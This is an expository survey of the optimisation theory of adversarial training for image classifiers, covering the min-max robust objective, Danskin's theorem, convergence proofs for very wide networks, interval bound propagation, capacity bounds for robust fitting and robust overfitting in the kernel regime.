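# Gradient dynamics of adversarial training and the global minima it reaches in over-parameterised networks

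## Adversarial training and the many ways to fit the data

Adversarial training is a method for fitting a classifier, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to its inputs do not change its predictions. An attacker can often make an ordinarily trained network misclassify an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In adversarial training, an attack procedure alters each training example at every step to raise the loss (the numerical penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions), and the optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered examples. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, describe adversarial training as the standard approach to training robust models.

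Modern networks are also over-parameterised, meaning they have far more weights than they need to fit the training data. Many different settings of the weights can fit the altered training set about equally well but produce different outputs for inputs outside it. The setting a training run reaches depends on the path gradient descent takes through the space of weights, as well as on the objective.

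### The objective and one step of training

The usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write θ for the weights, L for the loss, (x, y) for an input and its label, and δ for a perturbation from an allowed set S. The goal is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the distribution that produces the data. The set S is typically a ball, all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and ε is the perturbation radius. With p = ∞ the adversary may move every coordinate, such as every pixel, by up to ε. With p = 2 the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. In practice the trainer has only n examples, so the average runs over those, and the quantity to minimise is the robust loss

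R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

This objective is attractive because a low value guarantees robustness to every perturbation in the set, including ones nobody has thought of. For the two-class logistic loss, if the worst loss on an example is below ln 2, no allowed perturbation flips the prediction.

In the version of adversarial training that Cevher (2023) describes in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a lecture at EPFL, each step begins by drawing a small batch of examples. The algorithm holds the weights fixed and attacks each example to find a perturbation that makes the loss high. It then holds the perturbed inputs fixed, as if they were ordinary data, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. It averages these gradients over the batch and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The next time an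 example comes up, the attack starts afresh, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer raise the loss much.

The simplest attack for p = ∞ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves each coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, giving x + ε sign(∇ₓL). This would be the exact worst case if the loss were linear in x, but in a deep network it is only roughly linear, and only over short distances. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name ascends the loss, takes several smaller steps of the same kind and projects the result back into the ball after each one. For p = ∞, this projection means clipping every coordinate to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, so each weight update required seven extra gradient computations per example.

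### The gradient of a maximum

Freezing the perturbed inputs looks like a mistake. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, and the gradient calculation ignores this. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result of the 1960s about functions of the form φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y). Suppose that the gradient of L in θ is continuous and that at the current θ exactly one perturbation, δ̂, attains the maximum. Then

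∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ̂, y), with δ̂ held fixed.

This is because δ̂ is already the adversary's best choice. After a tiny change in θ, choosing the perturbation again would not increase the loss to first order, so the first-order change in φ comes entirely from the change in θ.

This fails when several perturbations are equally bad, because the theorem then gives only a directional derivative. The rate of change of φ in a direction h is the largest value of h·∇L over all the worst perturbations. Mądry and colleagues inferred that stepping against the gradient at any one of them, if it is nonzero, still decreases φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) refuted this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, and Cevher gives a one-line version. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. If we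 pick δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so a descent step moves θ to the left and increases |θ|, whatever the step size. The original proof showed that φ rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction, but directional derivatives are one-sided, so at a kink the function can rise in both directions.

It is unclear how much the lack of guaranteed descent matters in practice. Cevher remarks that it does not seem to hurt. Latorre and colleagues, who propose a corrected direction, report gains early in training for some smooth networks, but concede that the usual method still does better on a common architecture and that theory does not explain why. The lack of guaranteed descent matters more for proofs, since one cannot assume that a small enough step lowers the robust loss.

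A second, wider gap is that Danskin's theorem needs an exact maximiser, and nobody can reliably compute one for a deep network because the loss as a function of δ has many local maxima. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states a version of the theorem that covers networks with kinks, such as those built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). That version still requires at least one globally optimal perturbation, and a suboptimal one can yield a zero gradient, which stalls training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to training with PGD, and relies instead on the observation that the method works.

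Such training therefore works on a different quantity, which Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) call the surrogate loss in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. It is the average loss at the perturbed inputs that the chosen attack returns. The surrogate loss never exceeds the robust loss, because the attack returns some allowed perturbation while the robust loss uses the worst one. It is also less well behaved than the robust loss. A slight change in the weights can move the attack to a different local maximum, so the surrogate loss need not be continuous in the weights, as Gao and colleagues note.

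A surrogate loss near zero shows only that the network resists the attack used in training. A network can resist a one-step attack and still be highly vulnerable to PGD. The evidence for PGD itself is somewhat reassuring. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses clustered tightly. They acknowledge that this does not exclude isolated, much worse perturbations that gradient methods rarely find.

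### The linear case, where the attack is exact

For a linear classifier all these difficulties nearly vanish, which is why so much of the theory starts there. The classifier outputs w·x and predicts its sign, and labels are +1 or −1, so y w·x is positive exactly when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes this quantity by y w·δ. The dual norm ‖w‖ₚ* is by definition the largest value that w·δ can take when ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ 1, with 1/p + 1/p* = 1. An adversary with radius ε can therefore push y w·x down by ε‖w‖ₚ* and no further. The exponential loss exp(−y w·x) rises as y w·x falls, so its worst value is

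max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of exp(−y w·(x + δ)) = exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖ₚ*).

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) build their analysis on this formula in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*. The logistic loss similarly becomes ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖ₚ*)). The result is an ordinary loss with a norm of the weights inside the exponent and no inner maximisation.

The worst perturbation also has a closed form. For p = ∞, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the worst perturbation is δ = −εy sign(w). A single FGSM step computes this perturbation, so the surrogate loss equals the robust loss in this case. For p = 2, the worst perturbation is δ = −εy w/‖w‖₂. In both cases, every example of a class receives the same shift.

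Ties between worst perturbations remain only at special points. With p = ∞, if some weight is exactly zero, perturbing that coordinate doesn't change the loss, so every allowed perturbation of it is equally bad. The ℓ1 norm has a kink at the same point, and Feng and Paudice set its slope to zero there, as the software library PyTorch does. This choice is harmless for the theory because the robust loss is convex in w. Any gradient at an exact worst perturbation is therefore a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the graph from below, and convex optimisation methods can use subgradients even when a single step fails to reduce the loss.

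### Many robust fits, none of them finite

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) write in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that deep models have several orders of magnitude more parameters than training examples. They expect the training loss to have a great many global minimisers, only a small subset of which do well on new data. Adversarial training narrows the choice of minimisers but still leaves more than one, because the robust loss constrains the network only within a small ball around each of the n training inputs.

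Many weight vectors can fit the data robustly even with only two examples and two weights. Feng and Paudice use a dataset with inputs (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/4. By the formula above, a weight vector (w₁, w₂) keeps both examples on the correct side after the worst attack whenever w₁ > 0 and w₂ > −w₁/3. Both (1, 0) and (2, 1) meet these conditions, but they differ in robust margin, the smallest correctly signed output over all examples and allowed perturbations when the weights have a fixed norm. At Euclidean norm 1, the direction of (1, 0) has a robust margin of 0.25, and that of (2, 1) has about 0.22.

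None of these vectors minimises the loss. Multiplying any w in the wedge by a factor t scales both y w·x and ε‖w‖ₚ* by t, so as t grows, the exponent −t(y w·x − ε‖w‖ₚ*) goes to minus infinity and the worst loss goes to zero. An exponential is never zero, so a larger t always gives a lower loss, and the minimum is approached only as t goes to infinity. The same holds for the logistic loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) made this point for training without an adversary in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. The size of w diverges, but the predicted class depends only on its direction, so the meaningful outcome of training, and the robust minimiser in this setting, is the limit of w/‖w‖.

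Li and colleagues prove that the robust exponential loss has infimum zero and no finite minimiser when ε is below a threshold, which is the largest distance, in the attack's norm, that a separating boundary can keep from all the training points. Above this threshold, some allowed perturbation makes the data inseparable, and the loss has a single finite minimiser, which clean training with an explicit penalty on ‖w‖ₚ* would also give. In the two-point example, the threshold is ε = 1/2, the radius at which the adversary can move both inputs to the origin, where a linear model without an offset outputs zero.

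Below the threshold, something other than the loss must determine the direction. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some minimisers rather than others without any explicit penalty. Soudry and colleagues stress that this bias depends on the method, since replacing gradient descent with the adaptive optimiser Adam changes the selected direction. Theorists often study implicit bias through gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, in which the weights follow the smooth curve dθ/dt = −∇R(θ). This removes the step size from the analysis, and Tsilivis and colleagues chose it partly to avoid technical difficulties at points where the norm is not differentiable. Feng and Paudice object that practitioners use large steps, under which the loss need not fall steadily.

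A limiting direction also only approximates the direction reached in a finite training run. In clean training on separable data, Soudry and colleagues find that the loss shrinks like 1/t after t steps, while the error in direction typically shrinks only like 1/log t. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the number of steps.

### Zero loss and lowest loss

It would be easy to read "reaches a global minimum" as "reaches zero loss". For exponential and logistic losses on robustly separable data the lowest possible value is indeed zero, if only as a limit. Squared loss behaves differently. Without an adversary, an over-parameterised linear model can fit every target exactly with finite weights. With one, the error y − w·x shifts by up to ε‖w‖ₚ* in whichever direction makes it larger, so the worst squared loss is

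(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖ₚ*)².

This is zero only if the model fits the example exactly and w is zero, which is impossible unless the target is also zero. Otherwise, the lowest attainable robust loss is positive, and reaching it may require smaller weights that no longer fit the data exactly. A nonlinear network could in principle reach zero robust loss by staying constant at the correct value across each ball. In general, however, a robust minimiser under squared loss has positive robust training loss, so a positive final value does not show that the optimiser failed.

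### Existence, training and new data

Claims that adversarial training "works" can conflate three questions, one of which is whether a robust fit exists. Gao and colleagues assume that the perturbation sets of differently labelled examples do not touch, since no function can give two labels to the same point. Even then, the network may be too small to represent the fit. Mądry and colleagues saw low-capacity networks trained against PGD end up predicting one class for every input.

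Even when a robust fit exists, whether training reaches it depends on the dynamics. In a deep network, the loss is not convex in the weights, the attack is inexact, and the computed gradient may not give a descent direction, so the existence of a robust fit is little evidence that training will find it.

Two measures describe how the chosen fit performs on new data. Clean test error is the share of new, unperturbed examples that the model misclassifies. Robust test error is the share of new examples that it misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation. Leaving an input unchanged counts as an allowed perturbation, so robust test error is always at least as high as clean test error.

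The wedge of fits above shows why we cannot answer this last question from the training loss. Suppose a new input (0.1, 0.6) has true label +1. The classifier (2, 1) classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation, while (1, 0) is correct on the unperturbed input but can fail under an allowed perturbation. For another positive input, (0.3, −0.7), the classifier (1, 0) is correct under every allowed perturbation, while (2, 1) is wrong even without one. Scaling up either classifier drives the robust training loss to zero, and which has the lower test error depends entirely on where new data fall. In deep networks, the training loss can be a poor guide to test error even within a single run. Tsilivis and colleagues point to robust overfitting, in which robust test error starts to rise again while the robust training loss is still falling.

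## How gradient descent reaches low robust training loss in very wide networks

The robust loss of a linear classifier is convex, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. Neural networks have no such guarantee, but adversarial training usually lowers their training loss if they are large enough. Gao and colleagues first attempted to prove this, and *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) greatly reduced the network width the proof requires. Both proofs concern the kernel regime, in which each layer has so many units that training barely changes any single weight and the network's output is nearly linear in the weights.

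### Where the standard proof breaks

The usual proof for training without an adversary tracks the network's outputs on the n training inputs. When gradient flow adjusts the weights to fit example j, the output on example i also changes, in proportion to the inner product ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ) of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. These inner products form an n-by-n matrix. As long as its smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant, no pattern of errors across the examples can persist, and the training loss decays exponentially. In a very wide network, the matrix starts close to a fixed limit and stays close to it during training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the function that gives the limit's entry for any pair of inputs.

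In adversarial training, the attack changes the inputs at every step. The standard argument works only if the loss is at least roughly smooth in the weights, but the surrogate loss can jump whenever the attack switches to a different local maximum. Reducing the step size does not help because it does not make the jump smaller.

An exact attack would remove the jumps, since the robust loss is continuous. But the network would then have to fit a whole ball of inputs around each example, and the eigenvalue argument applies only to a fixed list of n inputs. Gao and colleagues note that the matrix of gradients need not have full rank in this case.

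### Treating the attack as an opponent

Gao and colleagues get around this with an argument from online learning, which studies decisions under changing losses. In each round, a learner chooses weights θₜ, then an opponent who sees them picks a loss function ℓₜ. The learner incurs the loss ℓₜ(θₜ) and takes a gradient step on ℓₜ. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights over the same rounds. If the loss functions are convex, gradient descent keeps regret low however the opponent picks them.

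Adversarial training fits this description exactly. In round t, the attack uses the current weights θₜ to compute perturbed inputs. With those inputs held fixed, the network's average loss on them is a function of its weights alone, ℓₜ(θ). Its value at θₜ is the surrogate loss, and its gradient there is the one that adversarial training computes. The perturbed inputs can change arbitrarily between rounds, because the proof only differentiates within a round.

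Let θ* be any fixed weights to compare with, gₜ the gradient in round t, and α the step size. One step changes the squared distance to θ* as follows:

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² = ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2α gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + α²‖gₜ‖².

If ℓₜ is convex, gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) is at least ℓₜ(θₜ) − ℓₜ(θ*). So whenever θₜ pays much more than θ* would, the step brings the weights closer to θ*. This cannot go on for long, because a squared distance cannot fall below zero. Adding up T rounds and rearranging gives

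(1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(θₜ) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(θ*) + ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/(2αT) + αG²/2 + e,

where G is the largest gradient norm and e is an allowance for the network's loss not being quite convex in its weights.

The remaining step is to bound ℓₜ(θ*), the loss of θ* on the inputs from round t. The attack chose these inputs to raise the loss of θₜ, so the loss of θ* on them is at most its loss on the inputs that are worst for θ*. Hence ℓₜ(θ*) ≤ R(θ*), where R(θ*) is the robust loss of θ*. If some network near the starting point has low robust loss, the average surrogate loss during training must also become low.

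The right-hand side of this bound contains the worst-case loss of θ*, but the left-hand side contains only the loss that the training attack achieved. The proof holds for any attack, even one that returns every input unchanged, in which case it shows only that the clean training loss becomes small. The bound therefore guarantees little about robustness when the attack is weak. If the attack is exact, the surrogate loss equals the robust loss, so the trained network is robust on its training set.

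The bound also applies to the average loss over the run, or the lowest loss along the way, rather than the loss at the final weights. I don't think this is a serious defect, because a trainer can save the weights with the lowest surrogate loss. Also, if the average is at most τ, at most half the steps can have a surrogate loss above 2τ.

### Why the loss is nearly convex

The usual losses are convex in the network's output. If the output were linear in the weights, the loss would be convex in the weights too, and e would be zero. In a very wide network, the output is close to linear in the weights.

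A two-layer network with m hidden units computes f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x). Assume that the output weights aᵣ are fixed at +1 or −1, that training changes only the wᵣ, and that the slope of the activation σ varies smoothly. Moving the weights a total distance r then changes the gradient of f by at most order r/√m, so e is of order r²/√m, which vanishes as the network widens. If r is the distance from the starting weights to θ*, requiring each error term to be about τ gives a step size of order τ, about r²/τ² steps, and a width of order r⁴/τ².

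ReLU has a kink at zero, so it needs a separate argument. A ReLU unit's output is linear in its weights until the unit switches on or off. In Zhang and colleagues' scaling, the unit's pre-activation, which determines whether it is on, typically has size 1/√m at initialisation, while its weights move by at most r/m^(2/3). Only a fraction of order r/m^(1/6) of the units therefore start with pre-activations close enough to zero to switch. This keeps the network within order r²/m^(1/6) of a model that is linear in the weights.

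The approximation has to hold for every input the attack might choose, not just for n of them. The natural approach is to lay a fine grid over the input space and add up the probabilities that the approximation fails at each grid point. The grid has about exp(d log m) points, where d is the input dimension. The sum then stays small under the failure probabilities from earlier work only if the width is exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues show that the probability of failure at any one input is far smaller, at most exp(−c·m^(1/3)) for some constant c, so a width of roughly d³ is enough for this step. Gao and colleagues, who treat deep networks, convert a change in the input into an equivalent change in the first trained weight matrix, so they can reuse existing bounds for fixed inputs.

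### Convergence with and without projection

The theorem for deep networks concerns H hidden layers of m ReLU units each, with the input and output layers fixed after random initialisation. All inputs and perturbed inputs lie on the unit sphere. After every gradient step, the algorithm projects the weights back into a neighbourhood of their starting values, in which no layer's weight matrix has moved by more than r/√m. Three conditions must hold, up to constants:

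- the width m is at least r⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and at least d²
- the step size is at most τ/(mH²)
- the number of steps is about r²/(mτα), which is r²H²/τ² at the largest allowed step size.

With high probability, the lowest surrogate loss during training is then within τ of the lowest robust loss of any network in the neighbourhood.

The required width is polynomial but enormous. With ten hidden layers and τ = 0.1, the factor H¹⁶/τ⁷ alone is 10²³. The bound gets worse as depth increases, which does not match practice, and Gao and colleagues list this among the limitations. They also concede that nobody projects the weights in practice, and conjecture that the projection is unnecessary.

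They prove this for the two-layer network with a smooth activation, under the conditions derived above. Suppose the weights move more than 3r from where they started. Since θ* lies within r of the start, their distance to θ* has grown from at most r to at least 2r. A step increases this distance appreciably only when the current surrogate loss is already close to R(θ*) or lower, so the surrogate loss must have been within τ of the target at some point before the weights left the region.

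Zhang and colleagues avoid projection more directly for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks. In their scaling, each unit's gradient has norm at most m^(−1/3), where m is the width, so T steps with step size α move each unit's weights by at most αT/m^(1/3). If the network is wide enough, every unit therefore stays close to its initial weights throughout training.

### Is there a robust network near the start?

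The theorems so far only compare training with the best network nearby, which might itself have a high loss. Gao and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about the NTK's function space, which consists of weighted sums of the kernel centred at various inputs, together with their limits. They assume that for every τ this space contains a function within τ of the correct label throughout every training example's perturbation set. A wide enough network near its random initialisation can approximate such a function, so a two-layer network of width order r⁴/τ² reaches a surrogate loss of at most τ with probability 0.99.

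The assumption is mild. Many activations give a kernel whose function space can approximate any continuous function on the sphere, and if the perturbation sets of differently labelled examples do not touch, some continuous function takes the right value on all of them. The required width depends on r, which in turn depends on the data, the perturbation sets and τ in a way that the general theorem leaves unspecified. For one activation, the squared ReLU, Gao and colleagues work out r and find a required width of order (1/τ)^(d+1), times a logarithm and a constant that depends on the data. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 numbers, so at τ = 0.1 this comes to 10³⁰⁷³ units before including the logarithm and the constant. Gao and colleagues say this part of their analysis offers only qualitative guidance.

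Zhang and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on d by constructing the robust function explicitly. They scale inputs to length 1, and the adversary may move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. Let s be the smallest distance between any two training inputs. The function is

f*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x),

where q is a polynomial in one variable that should be close to 1 when x is a perturbed version of xᵢ and close to 0 when x is a perturbed version of another example. For unit vectors, the inner product determines the distance. A perturbed version of xᵢ has an inner product with xᵢ of at least 1 − ε²/2. A perturbed version of another example lies at least s − ε away, so its inner product with xᵢ is at most 1 − (s − ε)²/2. The polynomial must climb from 0 to 1 between these two values, and the gap between them is

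[(s − ε)² − ε²]/2 = s(s − 2ε)/2.

A polynomial that rises steeply needs a high degree. For any κ with 0 < κ ≤ s(s − 2ε), a degree of (24/κ) ln(48n/τ) is enough to keep the total error of f* on each perturbed example below τ/3. The coefficients can grow exponentially with the degree, and the width needed to approximate the polynomial grows with them. Since the degree scales as (1/κ) ln(n/τ), the required width is polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/κ).

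How large this is depends heavily on s. Zhang and colleagues argue that s is about √(3/2) ≈ 1.22 for random high-dimensional data in their normalisation, and that ε is usually at most 0.05 in practice. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target loss is 0.1, so that n/τ = 100,000. With κ at its largest allowed value, (n/τ)^(1/κ) comes to:

| Smallest distance s | With ε = 0.05 | With ε = 0 |
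|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | about 4,600 | about 2,300 |
| 1.0 | about 360,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |
| 0.2 | 10²⁵⁰ | 10¹²⁵ |

A single close pair of training inputs can thus ruin the guarantee, even if the two have the same label. Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 images from CIFAR-10 and found that very few had a close neighbour in the training set. They suggest leaving those few out and counting them as errors. They also acknowledge that without an adversary (the ε = 0 column), the bound does not shrink to the much milder requirement of standard training.

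The required width is an unspecified polynomial in the figure of 4,600, and the proof shows that this polynomial is steep. One condition in the online-learning part is a width of at least order n⁸, or 10³² for 10,000 examples. The construction of f* requires a far larger width. For s = 1.22, the formula above gives a degree of about 270, the bound on the coefficients is then around 10⁴⁸⁸, and the width in the proof exceeds the square of that bound. "Polynomial" here describes how the required width scales with d when κ stays fixed. This scaling does not explain why a network with a few thousand units per layer trains successfully.

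None of these theorems bounds the error on new data, and f* shows why low robust training loss does not ensure that this error is low. It places one bump around each training input and is close to zero everywhere else. A new image at a typical distance from all the training images would get an output near zero, whose sign means little. Training need not end up at f*, but the proof would still hold if it did. Determining how wide networks in the kernel regime behave on test data requires a different analysis.

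### Training on certified bounds

The guarantees above hold only against the training attack. Certified training removes this limitation by replacing the attack with a bound on the worst case. The most common version, interval bound propagation (IBP), allows every input coordinate to vary by up to ε and computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit, layer by layer. For a hidden unit with weights w, the weighted input lies between w·x − ε‖w‖₁ and w·x + ε‖w‖₁. IBP then computes the output using the lower limit of every unit that pushes it towards the correct label and the upper limit of every unit that pushes it away. The true worst-case output is never lower than this value. Training minimises the loss at this value, so its objective is never below the robust loss, whereas the surrogate loss is never above it.

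Gao and colleagues remarked that their analysis could extend to certified training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) disagree in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They argue that the earlier proofs need a concrete perturbed input, which interval bound propagation (IBP) does not have because each unit's bound may correspond to a different perturbation. But the IBP objective is a fixed, continuous function of the weights, so they can use the eigenvalue argument from standard training.

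The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss. It assumes that no perturbed version of one training input is parallel to a perturbed version of another. If ε is small enough and the network is wide enough, training reaches zero certified error with high probability, so the network provably classifies every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation. This is a stronger result than a low surrogate loss.

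The proof works only for a very small radius ε. The radius must be below a cap of order η²λ₀²/(d^2.5·n⁴), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix and η is the allowed probability of failure. The theorem as printed has n³, but its derivation gives n⁴. For n = 10,000 images of d = 784 pixels, the denominator is about 10²³. As ε approaches the cap, the required width goes to infinity, and above the cap the proof fails at any width.

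This happens because widening the network loosens the bounds. IBP assumes the worst perturbation for each hidden unit separately, even though no single input could be the worst for all of them at once. At initialisation, each of the m hidden units adds slack of order εd/√m, for a total of order εd√m. The distance the weights can safely move also grows like √m, so extra width gives no net benefit and only a smaller ε helps.

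An experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. They used IBP at a fixed radius to train two-layer networks to tell handwritten 2s from 5s in MNIST. At ε = 0.04 the certified training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units, and at larger radii it was near 50%, no better than guessing. But 0.04 is so far above the theoretical cap that the experiment cannot confirm where the cap lies. Neither the theorem nor the experiment covers the usual practice of raising ε gradually from zero.

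### How many parameters a robust fit needs

Some of this extreme width may be needed for the task itself, because the class of functions must be flexible enough to contain a robust fit for every dataset. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A network class with VC dimension of order n log n can fit any n points in the ordinary sense, but Gao and colleagues prove that robust fitting requires a VC dimension of at least order nd. Their bound applies to any class that, for every set of n points more than 2ε apart and every labelling of them, contains a function that gives the correct label throughout the Euclidean ball of radius ε around each point.

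The proof places n/2 clusters far apart, each consisting of d points packed closely together, and gives all nd/2 points arbitrary labels. In each cluster, a flat boundary separates the positive points from the negative ones. Because the points are so close together, the surface of a ball of radius ε is almost flat at their scale, so one ball on each side of the boundary can contain all the cluster's points on that side. A function that is correct on all n balls is therefore correct on all nd/2 points. Since the labels were arbitrary, the class can label these points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is at least nd/2.

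The two balls in a cluster nearly touch, so the bound concerns radii close to the largest that the data permit. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) cover smaller radii in *The Cost of Robustness*. They measure difficulty by ρ, the perturbation radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled points, so the closest balls touch at ρ = 1. Fitting n points without robustness takes about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and robust fitting takes no more than that when ρ is below 1/(5n√d). The requirement grows with ρ. Some datasets require at least ρ²·min(n − 1, d) units in the first hidden layer, and for ρ above 1/(5√d), about nd²ρ⁴ parameters are always enough, again up to logarithmic factors.

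For 10,000 examples with d = 3,072, robustness requires no extra parameters only when ρ is below about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is too small to be useful in practice. The earlier example, with ε = 0.05 and a smallest distance of 1.22, is more realistic and gives ρ ≈ 0.08. The lower bound is then about 21 units in the first layer, and the upper bound is about 4 million parameters before constants and logarithms. Modern networks are easily that large. The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires a width above 10⁹⁰⁰ in the same setting. Most of that excess seems to come from crude approximation and from requiring the robust network's weights to be close to their random initial values, rather than from the task. However, Kim and colleagues choose their weights by hand, and no theorem here shows that gradient descent would find them.

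These capacity bounds concern the hardest possible dataset. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derive a bound for typical random data. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. They show that, with high probability, any model with p parameters of bounded size that fits n noisy examples has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. A smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, therefore needs about nd parameters (31 million in the example above), although roughly n can be enough for an ordinary fit.

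The law requires label noise, meaning that the input does not fully determine the label, and a model whose training error is lower than this noise would allow even a perfect predictor to achieve. Without noise the conclusion can fail. For example, if the label is one coordinate of the input, a linear model with d parameters fits any number of examples with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The input distribution must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means roughly that any slowly varying function is nearly constant on most of it, as on a high-dimensional sphere. The Lipschitz constant measures the steepest change anywhere, so a large value does not show that any particular training example has a harmful perturbation within ε. A model with fewer than nd parameters may still be robust around its training points, provided that it changes quickly elsewhere.

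## What long training does when a wide network behaves like a kernel method

The convergence theorems show that a very wide network can reach low surrogate loss. They do not describe the function it computes at that point or how that function changes if training continues. In the kernel regime with squared loss, training follows a linear differential equation, so we can write down the function at every time t.

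### The dynamics without an adversary

Let f₀ be the network's output function at initialisation, K the n-by-n NTK matrix for the training inputs, and u(t) the vector of training errors, with entries fₜ(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors gives

du/dt = −K u, so u(t) = e^(−Kt) u(0).

Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, the error shrinks like e^(−λt), so the network fits some patterns in the labels much sooner than others. If k(x) is the vector of kernel values between a new input x and the n training inputs, the output at x is

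fₜ(x) = f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) u(0).

As t goes to infinity, the exponential vanishes and the network fits every training label exactly. If the initial output is zero everywhere, the network converges to the kernel's minimum-norm interpolator, the function with the smallest norm in the NTK's function space among those that fit the data.

### How an attack changes them

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, extend this formula to adversarial training. A ball of allowed perturbations is awkward for gradient flow because the attack can hit its boundary, so they drop the ball. Their attack starts at xᵢ and follows the gradient of the loss upwards for a fixed time S, at a rate ηᵢ(t) that controls its strength. In the linearised version, the gradient of the output with respect to the input stays at its initial value ∇f₀(xᵢ). For a network with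 one output, the error then grows during the attack in proportion to its own size, and the attack ends up multiplying it by

gᵢ(t) = exp(ηᵢ(t) S ‖∇f₀(xᵢ)‖²).

The training errors now follow du/dt = −K G(t) u, where G(t) is the diagonal matrix of these multipliers. Fu and Wang give the solution

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−K Ξ(t))) u(0), with Ξ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ G(s) ds.

The only change from standard training is that Ξ(t) replaces t. Each example therefore has its own effective training time, which increases faster where the attack is stronger or the initial network is steeper. The formula is exact when the multipliers stay constant or all change in the same proportion. Otherwise the matrices K G(t) at different times need not commute, and the exponential of their integral is generally not the solution.

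### Why the effect of the attack fades

Fu and Wang then take training time to infinity. They assume that the accumulated multipliers grow without bound and that the perturbations are small enough to keep a rescaled version of K positive definite. Under these assumptions, e^(−K Ξ(t)) goes to zero and the network converges to f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ u(0), exactly the function that standard training reaches. They call this "degeneration" and propose it as the main cause of robust overfitting in deep networks. On this account, early stopping helps because it ends training while the accumulated multipliers still affect the learned function.

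The limit does not depend on the closed formula. If K is positive definite, uᵀK⁻¹u falls at the rate 2uᵀGu, which is at least 2‖u‖² because no multiplier is below 1. All training errors therefore go to zero. Every update adds a combination of the n kernel functions centred on the clean inputs, and only one such combination fits all n labels. Reweighting the examples therefore changes the order in which the network fits them but not the solution it reaches.

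This also shows how much depends on the kernel functions staying centred on the clean inputs. In practice, adversarial training uses gradients at the perturbed inputs. The difference is negligible in the theorem's limit because the input dimension d goes to infinity along with the layer widths. The network divides each weighted sum of inputs by √d, so a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length can still change the output while hardly affecting the kernel. It is unclear how well this describes a network with a fixed input dimension and a sizeable perturbation.

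The modified attack's perturbation has length |uᵢ|(gᵢ − 1)/‖∇f₀(xᵢ)‖, which shrinks with the training error. With a multiplier of 2 and an input gradient of length 1, an error of 0.5 produces a perturbation of length 0.5, and an error of 0.01 produces one of length 0.01. Once the network fits an example exactly, the attack no longer moves it, but an adversary with a fixed radius ε would still find a positive loss there. Keeping the perturbation at length ε would require a multiplier of 1 + ε‖∇f₀(xᵢ)‖/|uᵢ|, which becomes infinite at an exact fit, whereas the theory requires finite, continuous attack rates. The limit therefore has zero surrogate loss but may not be a robust minimiser.

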